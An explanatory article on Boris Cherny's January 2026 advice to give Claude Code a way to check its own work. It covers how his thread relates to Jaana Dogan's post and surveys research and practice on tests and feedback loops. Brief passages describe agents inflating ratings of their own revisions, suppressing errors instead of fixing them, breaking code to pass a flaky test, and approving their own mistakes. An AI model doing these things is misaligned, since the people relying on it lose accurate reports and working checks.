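# Boris Cherny's advice to let Claude Code verify its own work

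## What Cherny advised and how it came to be linked with Dogan's post

Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes and changes software for programmers. On 2 January 2026 Boris Cherny, the engineer who created it, posted thirteen tips for using it on the social network X. The last, which he called probably the most important, was to give Claude, the language model inside the tool, a way to verify its own work. He wrote that this makes the final result two to three times better. Programmers shared the thread for days, and Anthropic's documentation now gives the same advice. A few hours after Cherny's thread, Jaana Dogan, a Google engineer, posted that Claude Code had produced in one hour what her team had built over a year. Some press reports told the two stories together, which can make Cherny's advice look like a comment on her experience, even though he posted first.

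### Claude Code and coding agents

Cherny, who wrote the technical book *Programming TypeScript*, joined Anthropic in 2024 after nearly seven years at Meta, where he worked on Instagram's server architecture and on code quality. According to *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026), an interview write-up on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), most AI programming products at that time completed code or answered questions in a chat. Cherny tried removing most of the restrictions and letting the model read a whole code base, change files and use the terminal, where programmers type commands. The experiment grew into Claude Code, which he now heads.

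Claude Code is a coding agent, which is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results until it ends the task. Suppose a programmer reports that a booking form rejects 29 February. The agent finds the code behind the form and changes a few lines. It may then run the program, read the output and change the lines again. A chatbot would only print the corrected lines, and the programmer would have to paste them in and try them.

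A check is anything the agent can run or look at to find out whether its work is right. *Best practices*, in Anthropic's current documentation, gives tests, a build and a screenshot to compare as examples. A build turns source code into a program that can run, and it fails if the code contains certain errors. Many projects have a test suite, a collection of automatic tests that can be run with one or a few commands. In a verification loop, the agent does the work, runs a check, reads the result and corrects the work. Cherny called this a "feedback loop".

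Programmers on a team usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change to the code base that colleagues review before merging it. Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests each proposed change, but it often finds a mistake only after the agent has stopped working. Cherny's advice concerns checks that the agent can run while it can still fix mistakes.

The model also has a limited context window, which explains several of the tips. The window is the text the model can take into account at one time, and it has to hold every message in the session, every file Claude has read and the output of every command. According to *Best Practices for Claude Code*, an Anthropic guide, a single debugging session can use tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model may make more mistakes as the window fills. A new session starts without the old conversation,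 so lessons from earlier sessions are lost unless someone wrote them down.

### The thread of 2 January

Cherny said he was sharing his advice because many people had asked how he uses Claude Code. They had some reason to ask, since in late December he had posted that he had landed 259 pull requests in thirty days and that Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, had written every line. That is about 60 pull requests a week, with roughly 150 added lines in each. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the post on his blog.

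Commenters on the forum Hacker News found such a pace hard to believe. In the discussion of Cherny's thread, which frontpage copies, an engineer at a large technology company wrote that he was his team's busiest reviewer and had reviewed around 400 pull requests in all of 2025. Another commenter recalled that most of Cherny's pull requests were small, which fits the average. The doubt still matters to the advice because people who cannot read every change closely depend more on whatever checks the agent ran.

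Cherny wrote that he does little to customise Claude Code. He runs five sessions at once in his terminal and another five to ten on Anthropic's website. InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator*, which adds details from his replies, reports that each local session has its own copy of the project to avoid conflicts, and that he abandons 10 to 20% of sessions because something unexpected happens. He used Opus 4.5 for everything. It was slower than the smaller Sonnet model, but he found it needed less steering and so usually finished sooner. To prepare a pull request, he starts in plan mode, where Claude proposes what to do before editing anything, and revises the plan with Claude until he likes it. Claude then makes the edits, usually in one attempt.

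Other tips save him from repeating himself. His team shares a CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of a session. They add to it when Claude does something wrong, and at the time it was about 2,500 tokens long. During code review, he tags Claude on a colleague's pull request to have it add a lesson to the file. He also stores prompts as slash commands, which he runs by typing a short name. He uses one of them dozens of times a day to commit his changes and open a pull request.

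Cherny uses subagents for some recurring jobs. A subagent is a separate run of the model, with its own context window, that does one part of the work. VentureBeat (2026) describes two of his subagents. One simplifies the code after the main work is done, and the other, verify-app, runs end-to-end tests, which test the running program by carrying out a whole user task.

He also uses a hook, a command that the software around the model runs automatically at a set moment. His hook runs a formatting program each time Claude writes or edits a file, because untidy layout had sometimes made CI fail. The command reports success even if the formatter fails, so the hook tidies the code but doesn't show Claude whether the code works. The remaining tips deal with permissions and outside tools. Cherny approves familiar safe commands in advance instead of switching off all the permission prompts, and he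 has Claude search the team's Slack messages, query its data and fetch its error logs.

With the twelfth tip Cherny turned to tasks that run for a long time. He gave three options, which the January 2026 round-up *Claude Codes* quotes in full:

- Ask Claude, in the prompt, to verify its work with a background agent when it has finished.
- Use a Stop hook, which fires when the agent tries to stop, to do that "more deterministically". A model can overlook an instruction in a prompt, but the surrounding software runs the hook every time.
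- Use the ralph-wiggum plugin, an idea he credited to the programmer Geoffrey Huntley, which sends Claude back to the same prompt when it tries to finish.

The plugin on its own gives Claude another attempt, but how useful that is depends on whether Claude can find out what was wrong with the last one. For long runs, Cherny also turns off permission prompts so that Claude doesn't have to stop for his approval. He does this inside a sandbox, where a bad command can do little damage.

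The thirteenth tip applies to work of any length. Cherny wrote that verification is "probably the most important thing to get great results out of Claude Code". He named four kinds of check: running a shell command (an instruction typed into the terminal), running a test suite, trying the app in a browser, and trying it in a phone simulator (a program that imitates a phone on the computer). A test suite reports a pass or a fail, but with a browser the model has to decide whether the page looks right.

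Cherny's example from his own work is of the second kind. Claude uses a Chrome extension to test every change he lands to claude.ai/code, the web version of Claude Code. It opens the page, tries out the interface and "iterates until the code works and the UX [user experience] feels good". It is easy to see when a button does nothing, but whether an interface feels good is a matter of taste, and here the model that wrote the interface also judges it. Cherny did not say how often he agreed with its judgement.

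Anthropic has since distinguished more clearly between a feedback loop and a final check. Its course page *Give Claude a feedback loop* describes a loop that runs throughout the task, as many times as the work requires. A verifier subagent is one way to do the last check. It reviews the work in a fresh context window, without the assumptions that went into the code. The background agent in the twelfth tip is close to such a verifier, while the browser testing in the thirteenth is a loop. In August 2026, Cherny was still recommending tests and screenshots that let the model verify its own work.

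### What "2-3x the quality" leaves open

Cherny claimed that a feedback loop "will 2-3x the quality of the final result". He gave no measure of quality, no baseline, no set of tasks and no data.

The lack of a measure matters most, because the same phrase can describe very different improvements. Quality might mean the share of tasks that Claude gets right. That share can't double if it is already 60% without a check, and it can triple only if it starts at a third or less. Quality might instead mean freedom from defects. Cutting faulty changes from 10 in every 100 to 5 would then count as a doubling, though the share of sound changes would rise only from 90% to 95%. Or Cherny may have meant how much he has to correct in review, or how pleased he is with the outcome.

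The baseline is just as unclear. An agent that finds a test suite may run it without prompting, so "without a feedback loop" could mean no checking at all, tests without a browser, or only Claude's first draft. Cherny's experience is also largely with tasks on a product he created, in a code base whose instructions his team keeps up to date. He may have been able to iterate more than most users, too. A loop that continues until an interface feels good uses tokens on every pass, and one Hacker News commenter said that Anthropic's employees have no usage limits.

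Cherny, an experienced user, was probably estimating from practice, and it would take controlled measurement to show whether a factor of two to three holds up. The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour...* (2026) nevertheless stated as fact that the loop doubles or triples the quality of the output. VentureBeat went further, suggesting that verification was the likely reason for Claude Code's reported $1 billion in annual recurring revenue and adding that the agent "proves the code works". A passing check shows only that the code did what the check examined.

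### Dogan's post and her clarification

Jaana Dogan is a principal engineer at Google, responsible for the interface developers use to access the company's Gemini models. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she said that Google had been trying since the previous year to build distributed agent orchestrators, systems that coordinate several AI agents, and that there were various options and not everyone agreed. She described the problem to Claude Code, and "it generated what we built last year in an hour." PPC Land (2026) reported that the post received 5.4 million views within hours.

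Dogan's post was more careful than the headlines about it. She wrote that the result was not perfect and that she was still working on it. She advised sceptics to try a coding agent in a field where they are experts, and to build something complex "where you can be the judge of the artifacts."

Dogan gave more context over the next two days. Her prompt had been three paragraphs long and contained nothing proprietary. Google had built several versions of the system over the year, each with tradeoffs, and none was the clear winner. Her Claude Code version was a toy, not fit for production but useful as a starting point. It could hardly have been Google's real system, since The Decoder reports her as saying that the company allows Claude Code only for open-source projects. The quality of the design surprised her. Without instructions, Claude had arrived at the architecture she already knew was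 best.

Google's engineers spent the year building and comparing designs and trying to agree on one, while Claude spent the hour writing a simplified version of a design that had survived that process. On Hacker News, one commenter asked whether Dogan could have written the same description a year earlier. Another brought up the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Dogan's statement that she had not specified the design is a fair answer to this, but commenters also complained that they could see neither the prompt nor the code. Without those, an outsider cannot tell how much of the solution was already in the prompt. Similarly, an engineer named Gene Sobolev wrote in a post quoted by PPC Land that he had reproduced a three-year project in a couple of hours, but only because he had spent three years on it.

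Dogan herself was the check in her experiment. She could tell a good orchestrator from a bad one because she had spent a year on the problem. Cherny's tip is to give the agent a way to check its own work before a person looks at it. Dogan does not mention in her quoted posts whether Claude ran any tests, so her result is not evidence for or against the two- to threefold improvement he claims.

### Which post came first

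Each post's ID on X contains the time it was created, so the IDs establish the order of the posts. Dividing an ID by 4,194,304 (2 to the power of 22), dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970, in UTC.

| Post | Number | Time of creation |
|---|---|---|
| Cherny's opening post | 2007179832300581177 | 2 January 2026, 19:58:58 UTC |
| Dogan's post | 2007239758158975130 | 2 January 2026, 23:57:05 UTC |

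Dogan therefore posted three hours and 58 minutes after Cherny began his thread. PPC Land gives the time of her post as 12:57 AM on 3 January without naming a time zone, but this matches to the minute if the site was using Central European Time (UTC+1). Cherny's number dates only the first post in his thread, but in that post he said he was writing because other people had asked about his setup.

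The link between the two probably comes from The Decoder, whose 3 January article about Dogan ended with a section on Cherny's tips, published "around the same time". One version of the article opens with three key points, two summarising Dogan's story and the third giving Cherny's suggestion that Claude check its own work. Anyone who read only those points could take the suggestion as an explanation of her result or a response to it. Later that month, a Fortune (2026) article about Claude Code's sudden popularity also mentioned both the Google engineer's claim and Cherny.

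There is no known direct reply from Cherny to Dogan. PPC Land gathered reactions to her post, including one from Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, but none from Cherny. *Claude Codes* quotes both engineers separately and records no exchange between them. Cherny did answer questions about his thread on X and on Reddit. He may have written to Dogan somewhere that these accounts missed, but he started his thread before she published her post.

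## Why a check the agent can run improves its work

### One task with and without a check

Suppose the code behind the booking form that rejects 29 February has a list of month lengths in which February has 28 days. An agent without a check reads the bug report, finds the list, changes 28 to 29 and rereads its edit. The form will now accept the date in the report, so the agent writes a short summary and ends the task. But the form will also accept 29 February 2027, a day that does not exist, and nobody will know until a reviewer notices or a customer books it. Anthropic explains in its guide that Claude stops when the work looks done, and that without a check "looks done" is the only signal available, so the user has to find every mistake.

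Now suppose the agent can run the project's tests. It makes the same first edit and then carries on:

1. It runs the tests for the date code. One fails, and the output shows that the form accepted 29 February 2027 where the test expected a rejection.
2. It takes that date back to the code and sees that a fixed list cannot be right for every year. It replaces the entry for February with a calculation that depends on the year.
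3. It runs the date tests again and they pass, so it runs the whole test suite. A test that books 29 February 2028 crashes. The error names a file the agent has never opened, where the program schedules a reminder for the same date a year later, and 2029 has no 29 February.
4. It opens that file, moves such reminders to 28 February and runs the suite once more. Everything passes and the agent stops.

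The agent could have found the first mistake by rereading its edit, but it would hardly have found the second, which was in another file. The crash showed the agent where to look, but not whether the reminder belongs on 28 February or 1 March. Unless a test covers that, the agent has just picked one of the two dates.

Code suits this way of working unusually well because an agent can run it, which it can't do with a business plan. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems built around code, points out that an agent can test a program's behaviour by executing it and diagnose a failure from the traces it leaves.

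### Another attempt, a second look and new information

When an agent runs a check and revises its work, it gets error messages, another attempt, and a second look at what it wrote. A language model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so repetition alone will sometimes succeed, and the second look might help even if nothing had run. An experiment that compares this whole loop with a single attempt measures the combined effect of all three, not the effect of the error messages alone.

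Two early self-correction methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion (both 2023), had a model write an answer, criticise it and revise it, and both reported gains over a single answer. Jie Huang and colleagues then found that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make the answers worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that almost every new system now ties its criticism to something external, such as running the code or looking up a source. It concludes that improvement is not reliable without an external signal.

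*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) tested CodeLlama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on programming exercises and found that the gains from having models repair their own code were often modest once the extra attempts were counted. The models had trouble explaining what was wrong with their code. When experienced programmers wrote the explanations instead of GPT-4, 1.58 times as many repairs succeeded.

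Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment that tests the parts of a retry separately. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine. He used three code models small enough to run on a laptop, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). From two collections of short Python exercises, he took 290 cases, each pairing one exercise with one model that had failed it in eight earlier attempts. The model then got four new attempts at the exercise under each of several conditions. A case counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the public tests and a further set of tests that had not appeared in any prompt.

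The conditions differed in what the model saw before trying again. The "facts" were up to six failures from running the code, each with an input and the result the test required. In the placebo, İşcan replaced them with the same number of generic reminders about good code.

| What the model saw besides the exercise | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a blind retry) | 26 |
| A notice that its solution had failed | 23 |
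| Its failed code, the notice and the facts | 26 |
| The facts without the code | 15 |
| Its failed code, the notice and the placebo | 11 |
| Its failed code and the notice | 8 |

A second look at the failed code did harm on its own. Models that saw their failed code solved 8 cases, while models that started afresh solved 26, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests). The notice was probably not the cause, since models that got it without the code solved 23. When models could see their code, information from running it raised the total from 11 with the placebo to 26. That only matched the total for the blind retry, and each of these two conditions solved 20 cases that the other missed.

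Chen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that feedback helps by exposing errors, but they do not mention the tie. Even the advantage over the placebo is inconsistent. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo did better by two cases. In a later run on 69 cases where the failed code had been nearly right, the facts beat the placebo by one case.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a similar comparison with somewhat larger models, on 378 Python exercises with up to eight retries. A model with 1.5 billion parameters eventually solved 68.8% of the exercises when it saw its failed code and the test output, and 74.9% when it retried blindly. Repair with feedback solved 12.2 percentage points more than a single attempt, so it would have looked helpful without the comparison to blind retries. At 7 billion parameters, the figures were 81.0% with feedback and 82.0% with blind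 retries, too close to show which method was better.

Verma's explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. Between 33% and 68% of retries made after seeing the failed code were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries. Seeing failed code did less harm when first attempts were better, apparently because staying close to a nearly good draft is less harmful than staying close to a bad one. A model that solved 20% of the exercises at the first attempt lost 13.8 points when it saw its failed code without test output, while one that solved 71% lost 1.9. Consistent with this, Anthropic recommends that Claude Code users clear the conversation and start again with a better prompt after two failed corrections of the same problem.

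Even a blind retry needs a check. Both studies counted a case as solved if any attempt passed, so something had to run the tests and identify the passing attempt. Without a check, an agent that retries has no basis for deciding when to stop or which version to keep. A check is therefore useful as a filter even when its output doesn't help the model write the next attempt.

Whether a model can also learn from feedback seems to depend on the model and the feedback. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models with up to 120 billion parameters. On problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, ten attempts without feedback raised the share solved by 17.8 percentage points over the first attempt. The gain was 23.8 points when the model wrote its own feedback between attempts, and 35.1 points when another model,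 the best available teacher, wrote it. The last figure overstates the typical gain, because the researchers picked the best teacher for each model after seeing the results. The teachers also read the attempts rather than running them. Still, the results show that outside information can add a good deal to the gain from repeated attempts. Across the study's four kinds of task, the first five attempts brought 71% to 87% of the total gain.

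### What agents believed about their own revisions

These experiments used models much weaker than the ones in today's coding agents. *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested current agents and recorded the agents' assessments of their own revisions. The study asked four agents to write programs that mark a structure, such as a heart chamber or a tumour, in a medical image. Two were Claude models running in Claude Code and two were GPT models running in OpenAI's Codex. The marked area is called a mask. The standard measure of its quality is the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with an expert's mask to 1 for a perfect match.

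The study covered 13 tasks using X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT images. Each agent first wrote its program using labelled examples, and the researchers then froze the program and ran it on new images. The agent reviewed the resulting masks one case at a time, for up to five rounds each. It could look at the mask drawn over the image, rerun the program with other settings or edit the mask with code. After every round it rated the result from 0 to 100, without ever seeing the expert's mask or a true score.

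The agents changed the mask in 2,107 cases and rated their revision as better in 91% of them, but the Dice score rose in only 50%. In one case, an agent raised its rating from 45 to 65 while the Dice score fell from 0.85 to 0.46.

Looking at the masks still helped. Over all the masks, including those the agents left alone, 1,985 improved and 984 got worse. The worst tenth improved most, because an agent can see when a mask spills far beyond the organ. The ratings also matched the direction of a change 66.7% of the time, which is better than chance. But the agents were far too confident, and most of the benefit of looking came in the first round.

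The main comparison covered 14 pairings of a program with a task, all with Claude models. Both versions started from the same frozen programs and the same images. In one, the agent could judge its masks only by looking at them. In the other, it was also told the true Dice score after each round, a single number that does not show where the mask is wrong. The average score rose from 0.659 to 0.689 with self-review and to 0.790 with the true score. Of the masks that had failed at the start, with a score under 0.5, the agents rescued 30% with self-review and 85% with the true score. The error along the mask's boundary, which the agents were never told, was 47% lower with the true score than with self-review, so they were not merely improving the number they could see.

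Extra effort did not make up for the missing score. On four tasks, the researchers made agents complete all five rounds without the score, and rounds two to five added 0.004 to the average. With the true score, the same rounds added 0.119. In another test, agents spent an hour training their own program to estimate the score, but in the median run the program closed none of the gap. It could tell an easy image from a hard one but was poor at ranking two versions of the same mask, which is the comparison an agent needs when revising.

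Unlike in the placebo study, these agents used the true score to make better masks, not only to choose the best of several. Choosing accounted for just 0.012 of the 0.101 advantage over self-review, and the other 0.089 came from better masks. The difference between the studies may be due to stronger models, or to a score that rises by degrees, whereas a small model in İşcan's study got a handful of failed examples.

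A hospital can't compute the true score for a new patient, because that requires the expert's mask that the program is meant to replace. The 85% is therefore an upper limit that shows how much a perfect check would help. Ordinary software is easier to check, because a programmer can often write down what the program should do before it exists. The finding about looking applies more directly to Cherny's browser testing, where Claude has only its own judgement of whether a page feels good.

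### A simple model of the gain

A small calculation shows how much a check could add when it works purely as a filter. It is an illustration with invented numbers. The agent attempts a task, runs the check, and starts again if the check fails. Suppose that:

- each attempt is right with probability *p*;
- the check catches a share *d* of the wrong attempts;
- right attempts always pass;
- attempts are independent, so a failure says nothing about how the next attempt will go.

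An attempt passes if it is right, which has probability *p*, or if it is wrong and the check misses it, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The share of accepted work that is right is therefore

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

If *p* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.9, then 40 of every 100 attempts are right and pass. The check catches 54 of the 60 wrong ones and lets 6 through. So 46 attempts pass, and 40 of those, or 87%, are right. Without a check the figure would be 40%, so the check improves it by a factor of 2.17. Since 46 attempts in 100 pass, the agent also needs 2.17 attempts on average before one does. The two numbers are always equal in this model, so doubling the success rate takes twice as many attempts on average.

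This assumes the agent can keep trying indefinitely. If it must stop after three attempts, it delivers correct work 73% of the time and incorrect work 11% of the time. In the remaining 16% of cases, no attempt passes the check.

| Attempts that are right (*p*) | Wrong attempts caught (*d*) | Accepted work that is right | Improvement, and average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 87% | 2.17 |
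| 0.4 | 0.5 | 57% | 1.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 98% | 1.22 |

A check that catches only half the mistakes gives less than half the benefit of a perfect one. Even a perfect check can multiply the success rate by at most 1/*p*, so only a rate of a third or less can triple. If the check catches 90% of mistakes (*d* = 0.9), *p* must be at most about 0.26 for the rate to triple and 0.44 for it to double. If Cherny meant the share of tasks done correctly, his "2-3x" would fit an agent that gets between a quarter and just under half of its work right without a feedback loop. The factor shrinks as models improve, and with the same check it is only 1.22 at *p* = 0.8.

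That trend reverses when we count defects. At *p* = 0.4, the check cuts the share of wrong work from 60% to 13%, a factor of 4.6. At *p* = 0.8, it cuts the share from 20% to 2.4%, a factor of 8.2.

### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. Tasks differ in difficulty, so if one attempt fails, the next probably will too. Eight attempts had already failed on each of İşcan's cases, and four more blind attempts at each solved only 9% of the cases. In the extreme case, an agent always succeeds at 40% of its tasks and never at the other 60%. Retrying then fixes nothing, and a check can at most keep some of the wrong work from going out. Anchoring makes retries even less useful, because the agent may submit nearly the same program again.

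The model can also underestimate the agent's chance of success. It assumes that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, but the agent with the booking form knew more at its second attempt than at its first. When a failure points to its cause, *p* rises from one attempt to the next, and the agents that saw the true Dice score improved in this way.

Correct work can also fail the check. A test may be out of date or fail at random, and the agent may then break good code to make it pass. The size of *d* depends on the kind of test and what it covers. An agent that writes its own tests is likely to build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test, and the test will then miss the resulting mistakes.

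Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, found signs of this in Claude Code and Codex, using models of about the same generation as the one Cherny was using in January. They had the agents fix 200 bugs from open-source projects, once free to run code, and once told not to run tests and without the software the projects needed. The average share of bugs fixed rose from 68.5% to 69.75% when the agents could run code. The difference was not statistically significant, though with 100 bugs in each comparison the study could have missed a real gain of a few points. In more than half of the cases, the agents made a single edit, whether or not they could run code.

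In the formula, a rise that small corresponds to a *d* of about 0.06, as if the agents' checks had caught one wrong attempt in seventeen. The formula can't be used to tell whether the checks missed mistakes or the retries repeated them, but the failures suggest that the checks missed them. In 81% to 100% of the failures, depending on the agent and the set of bugs, the repair had passed the checks the agent chose to run and then failed the benchmark's official tests. More attempts would not have helped with those bugs, because the agent had seen no failure to correct and needed a check that would reject the faulty repair.

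## Choosing a check that fits the work

Most of the faulty repairs in the experiment by Lin and colleagues had passed the checks that the agents chose. Whoever picks a check therefore has to ask what would be different if the change were wrong, and whether the agent can observe it. If a wrong change makes the booking form accept 29 February 2027, the agent can catch this by running the date code. If a wrong change hides the "Book" button behind a banner, every date test will still pass, so the agent has to look at the page.

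### From a vague request to a pass condition

"Implement a function that validates email addresses" gives an agent nothing to measure its work against. *Best Practices for Claude Code* suggests a request that names the function, gives three cases and tells Claude to run the tests afterwards:

| Input | Required result |
|---|---|
| user@example.com | true |
| invalid | false |
| user@.com | false |

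The third case rules out the crudest solution, accepting anything that contains an @. But a function that accepts any text with an @, unless a dot comes straight after it, passes all three cases and still wrongly accepts "a@b@c". The cases also don't specify whether "user+news@example.com" is valid, so the person making the request has to decide.

The most useful test cases are usually at the edge of a rule. *Use tests as feedback*, an online programming lesson, uses the example of display names that must have 1 to 50 characters. Names of 1 and 50 characters should succeed, while an empty name and one of 51 should fail. If a programmer writes "less than 50" instead of "at most 50", only the 50-character name reveals the mistake. The lesson also tests something that already works, by checking that an existing user can still update a valid profile.

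Besides tests, Anthropic suggests conditions such as a web address that returns the success code 200 and a new field. For a failing build, Anthropic recommends in its guide pasting in the error and asking Claude to fix the root cause and confirm that the build succeeds. Without the instruction to fix the root cause, Claude could suppress the error instead.

Commands normally report success with an exit code of zero and failure with any other number. If a check takes several commands, Anthropic advises wrapping them in one command that exits with a nonzero code on failure, so the agent gets a single clear result.

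### What each kind of check catches

Some checks examine the code without running it. A compiler translates source code into a program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A type checker looks for the wrong kind of data, such as text where the program needs a number, and a linter looks for suspicious or untidy patterns. Other checks run the code. A unit test runs one small part, often a single function, on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Any check that runs code can be flaky, meaning it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code.

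| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | Broken language rules, wrong kinds of data | Wrong values of the right kind | Seconds to minutes, with no tests to write |
| Linter | Suspicious patterns, such as a variable nothing uses | Most wrong behaviour | Seconds |
| Unit test | A wrong result from one part on a chosen input | Inputs nobody chose, faults between parts | Often a fraction of a second |
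| End-to-end test | A user task that no longer works | Tasks and details outside the script | Seconds to minutes, more often flaky |
| Property test | Inputs that break a stated rule | Faults the rule allows | Runs the code hundreds of times |
| Differential test | Any difference from the old version | Mistakes both versions share | Needs both versions running |
| Screenshot comparison | Wrong layout, missing elements | Anything outside the picture, such as a dead button | Uses tokens for every image |
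| Driving the app in a browser or simulator | Dead buttons, faults nobody wrote a test for | Paths the agent doesn't try | Slow, uses tokens at every step |

In the booking form, a compiler, a type checker and a linter would all accept either 28 or 29 days in February, since both are whole numbers. A unit test can check that the date code rejects 29 February 2027. An end-to-end test that books 29 February 2028 also runs the code that crashed while scheduling a reminder for the following year, which the unit test never reaches.

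Claude Code already acts on compiler errors, linter warnings and failing tests when it sees them, so the checks at the top of the table need little preparation. Teams can also add their own rules. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) gives the example of rejecting any database change that deletes a column without first copying its data elsewhere. A program can enforce that rule exactly, but no general-purpose linter includes it.

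### End-to-end tests and the case for unit tests

*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, November 2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. The article recommends investing in end-to-end, property and differential tests, and choosing end-to-end tests if a team can focus on only one kind. Osmani argues that end-to-end tests are hard to pass with broken code because they check whether the whole feature works. They also give the agent a clear stopping point.

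Unit tests can pass while the feature is broken. *Agentic Verification* (Osmani, 2026) warns particularly about tests that use mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of a system. Suppose a payment service returns "accepted", but the agent mistakenly writes code that waits for "ok" and a mock that returns "ok". The unit test passes, but no customer can pay. An end-to-end test against the service's own test system would fail at the checkout.

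Osmani also says that end-to-end tests give better information about failures. He contrasts a unit test that reports only a timeout after 30 seconds with an end-to-end test that identifies the failed step and includes a screenshot of a payment form that never loaded. This comparison understates what unit tests can show. A good unit test shows the function, the input and the wrong result, while a failed checkout could be caused by any of the code behind it.

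Osmani acknowledges that unit tests are also faster and less flaky, and he advises keeping end-to-end tests to a small set that covers important tasks. If each of 50 tests fails at random once in 100 runs, about 40% of runs of the whole set will contain at least one false alarm. If each fails at random once in 1,000 runs, about 5% will.

An agent can use both kinds, running the type checker and the relevant unit tests after each edit and the end-to-end tests before it commits the change, which is when Osmani recommends running heavier tests. *Best Practices for Claude Code* has a sample CLAUDE.md that includes an instruction to prefer single tests to the whole suite, for speed. Osmani gives no measurements comparing the kinds of test, so his ranking is based on his argument and the team's experience.

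### A property test from start to finish

Hypothesis' *The Encode/Decode invariant*, an article from the makers of a Python library for property tests, uses a simple method of compressing text. The encoder replaces each run of identical characters with the character and a count, so "aaab" becomes "a, 3 times" and "b, once". The decoder turns the list back into text. Encoding a text and then decoding it should give back the original, and the test states this rule:

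```python
@given(text())
def test_decode_inverts_encode(s):
    assert decode(encode(s)) == s
```

The first line makes the library generate texts, and the last checks that each one is unchanged after the round trip. The test immediately found a bug in published code: the encoder crashed on an empty text. The article adds two lines that return an empty list in that case, and the test passes.

The article then breaks the encoder deliberately by deleting the line that resets the count when a new character begins. The test fails and reports the input "110":

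| Character read | What the faulty encoder does | Count afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts a run | 1 |
| 1 | Extends the run | 2 |
| 0 | Stores "1, twice" and starts a new run without resetting the count | 2 |
| End of text | Stores "0, twice" | 2 |

The decoder turns this into "1100". A programmer testing by hand might have tried "abc", "aaa" or "abb", and all three pass. The fault appears only when a different character follows a repeated one. The library shortens a failing input before reporting it, so the agent can reason about three characters instead of a long random string.

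However, the round-trip rule would still hold if both functions returned their input unchanged and compressed nothing. Checking an ordinary example as well, such as the expected encoding of "aaab", would catch this error.

Many programs can be checked against other rules. Osmani's examples include that an account balance never goes negative, that running a database migration twice has the same effect as running it once, and that a fast function agrees with a slow but simple one. For the booking form, the rule could be that it accepts exactly the same dates as a trusted calendar library.

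The number of inputs matters too. Hypothesis tries 100 by default. If a tool picked the day (1 to 31), the month and the year evenly at random, 100 tries would include 29 February of an ordinary year only about 18% of the time. With 1,000 tries the chance would be 87%. Telling the tool to also generate dates around the end of February is safer.

Osmani argues that generated inputs are a useful check on an agent's code because they don't share the agent's bias. That is true of the inputs, but the agent may still write the rule the code has to satisfy. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent read the code and documentation of more than 100 popular Python packages, infer rules and test them. It found real bugs, including one in the numerical library NumPy, where a function sometimes returned negative numbers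 from a distribution that has only positive ones.

The agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% valid. Among the reports a model had ranked highest, 86% were valid. One invalid report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent assumed the date must always be a Sunday, but for the Julian calendar the function deliberately returns a date that may fall on another day. An agent that was also fixing code might have broken the function by trying to correct it.

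Hypothesis, which turned this work into a Claude Code command, reports that models also restrict the inputs for no good reason, for example by limiting the length of a list. Telling them not to has not fully solved the problem. Anyone reviewing a property test should therefore check the range of inputs as well as the rule.

### A differential test with approved changes

When a team replaces an old system, the old system can supply the expected answers. Suppose a hotel rewrites the program that produces its booking confirmations. A differential test would work like this:

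1. Take a sample of real bookings, or generate random ones.
2. Give each booking to both programs.
3. Normalise the two outputs by removing differences that don't matter. Here the test reduces repeated spaces to one and replaces the time of printing with a fixed word.
4. Compare the results.
5. Look up any remaining difference in a list of approved changes, and fail if it isn't there.

Three bookings might give these results:

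| Booking | Old program | New program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nights at £90 | "Total:&nbsp;&nbsp;£180.00" | "Total: £180.00" | Pass: only the spacing differs |
| 1 night from 28 February 2028 | "Checkout: 1 March" | "Checkout: 29 February" | Pass: approved correction |
| 3 nights at £99.95, less 10% | "Total: £269.87" | "Total: £269.86" | Fail: unexplained difference |

The exact price of the third booking is £269.865. The old program rounded the half penny up, while the new one rounds it to the nearest even penny. Hardly anyone would think to test for this, but a large sample of bookings will contain such a price.

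Osmani recommends both normalising and keeping a list of approved changes, but either can hide a bug if it is too broad. Rounding every price to a whole pound would remove the third difference. Ignoring all checkout dates would allow the February correction, but it would also hide any new mistake in those dates. It is better to approve only the case where the old program skipped 29 February. The agent shouldn't be allowed to add to the list, because it could then approve its own errors.

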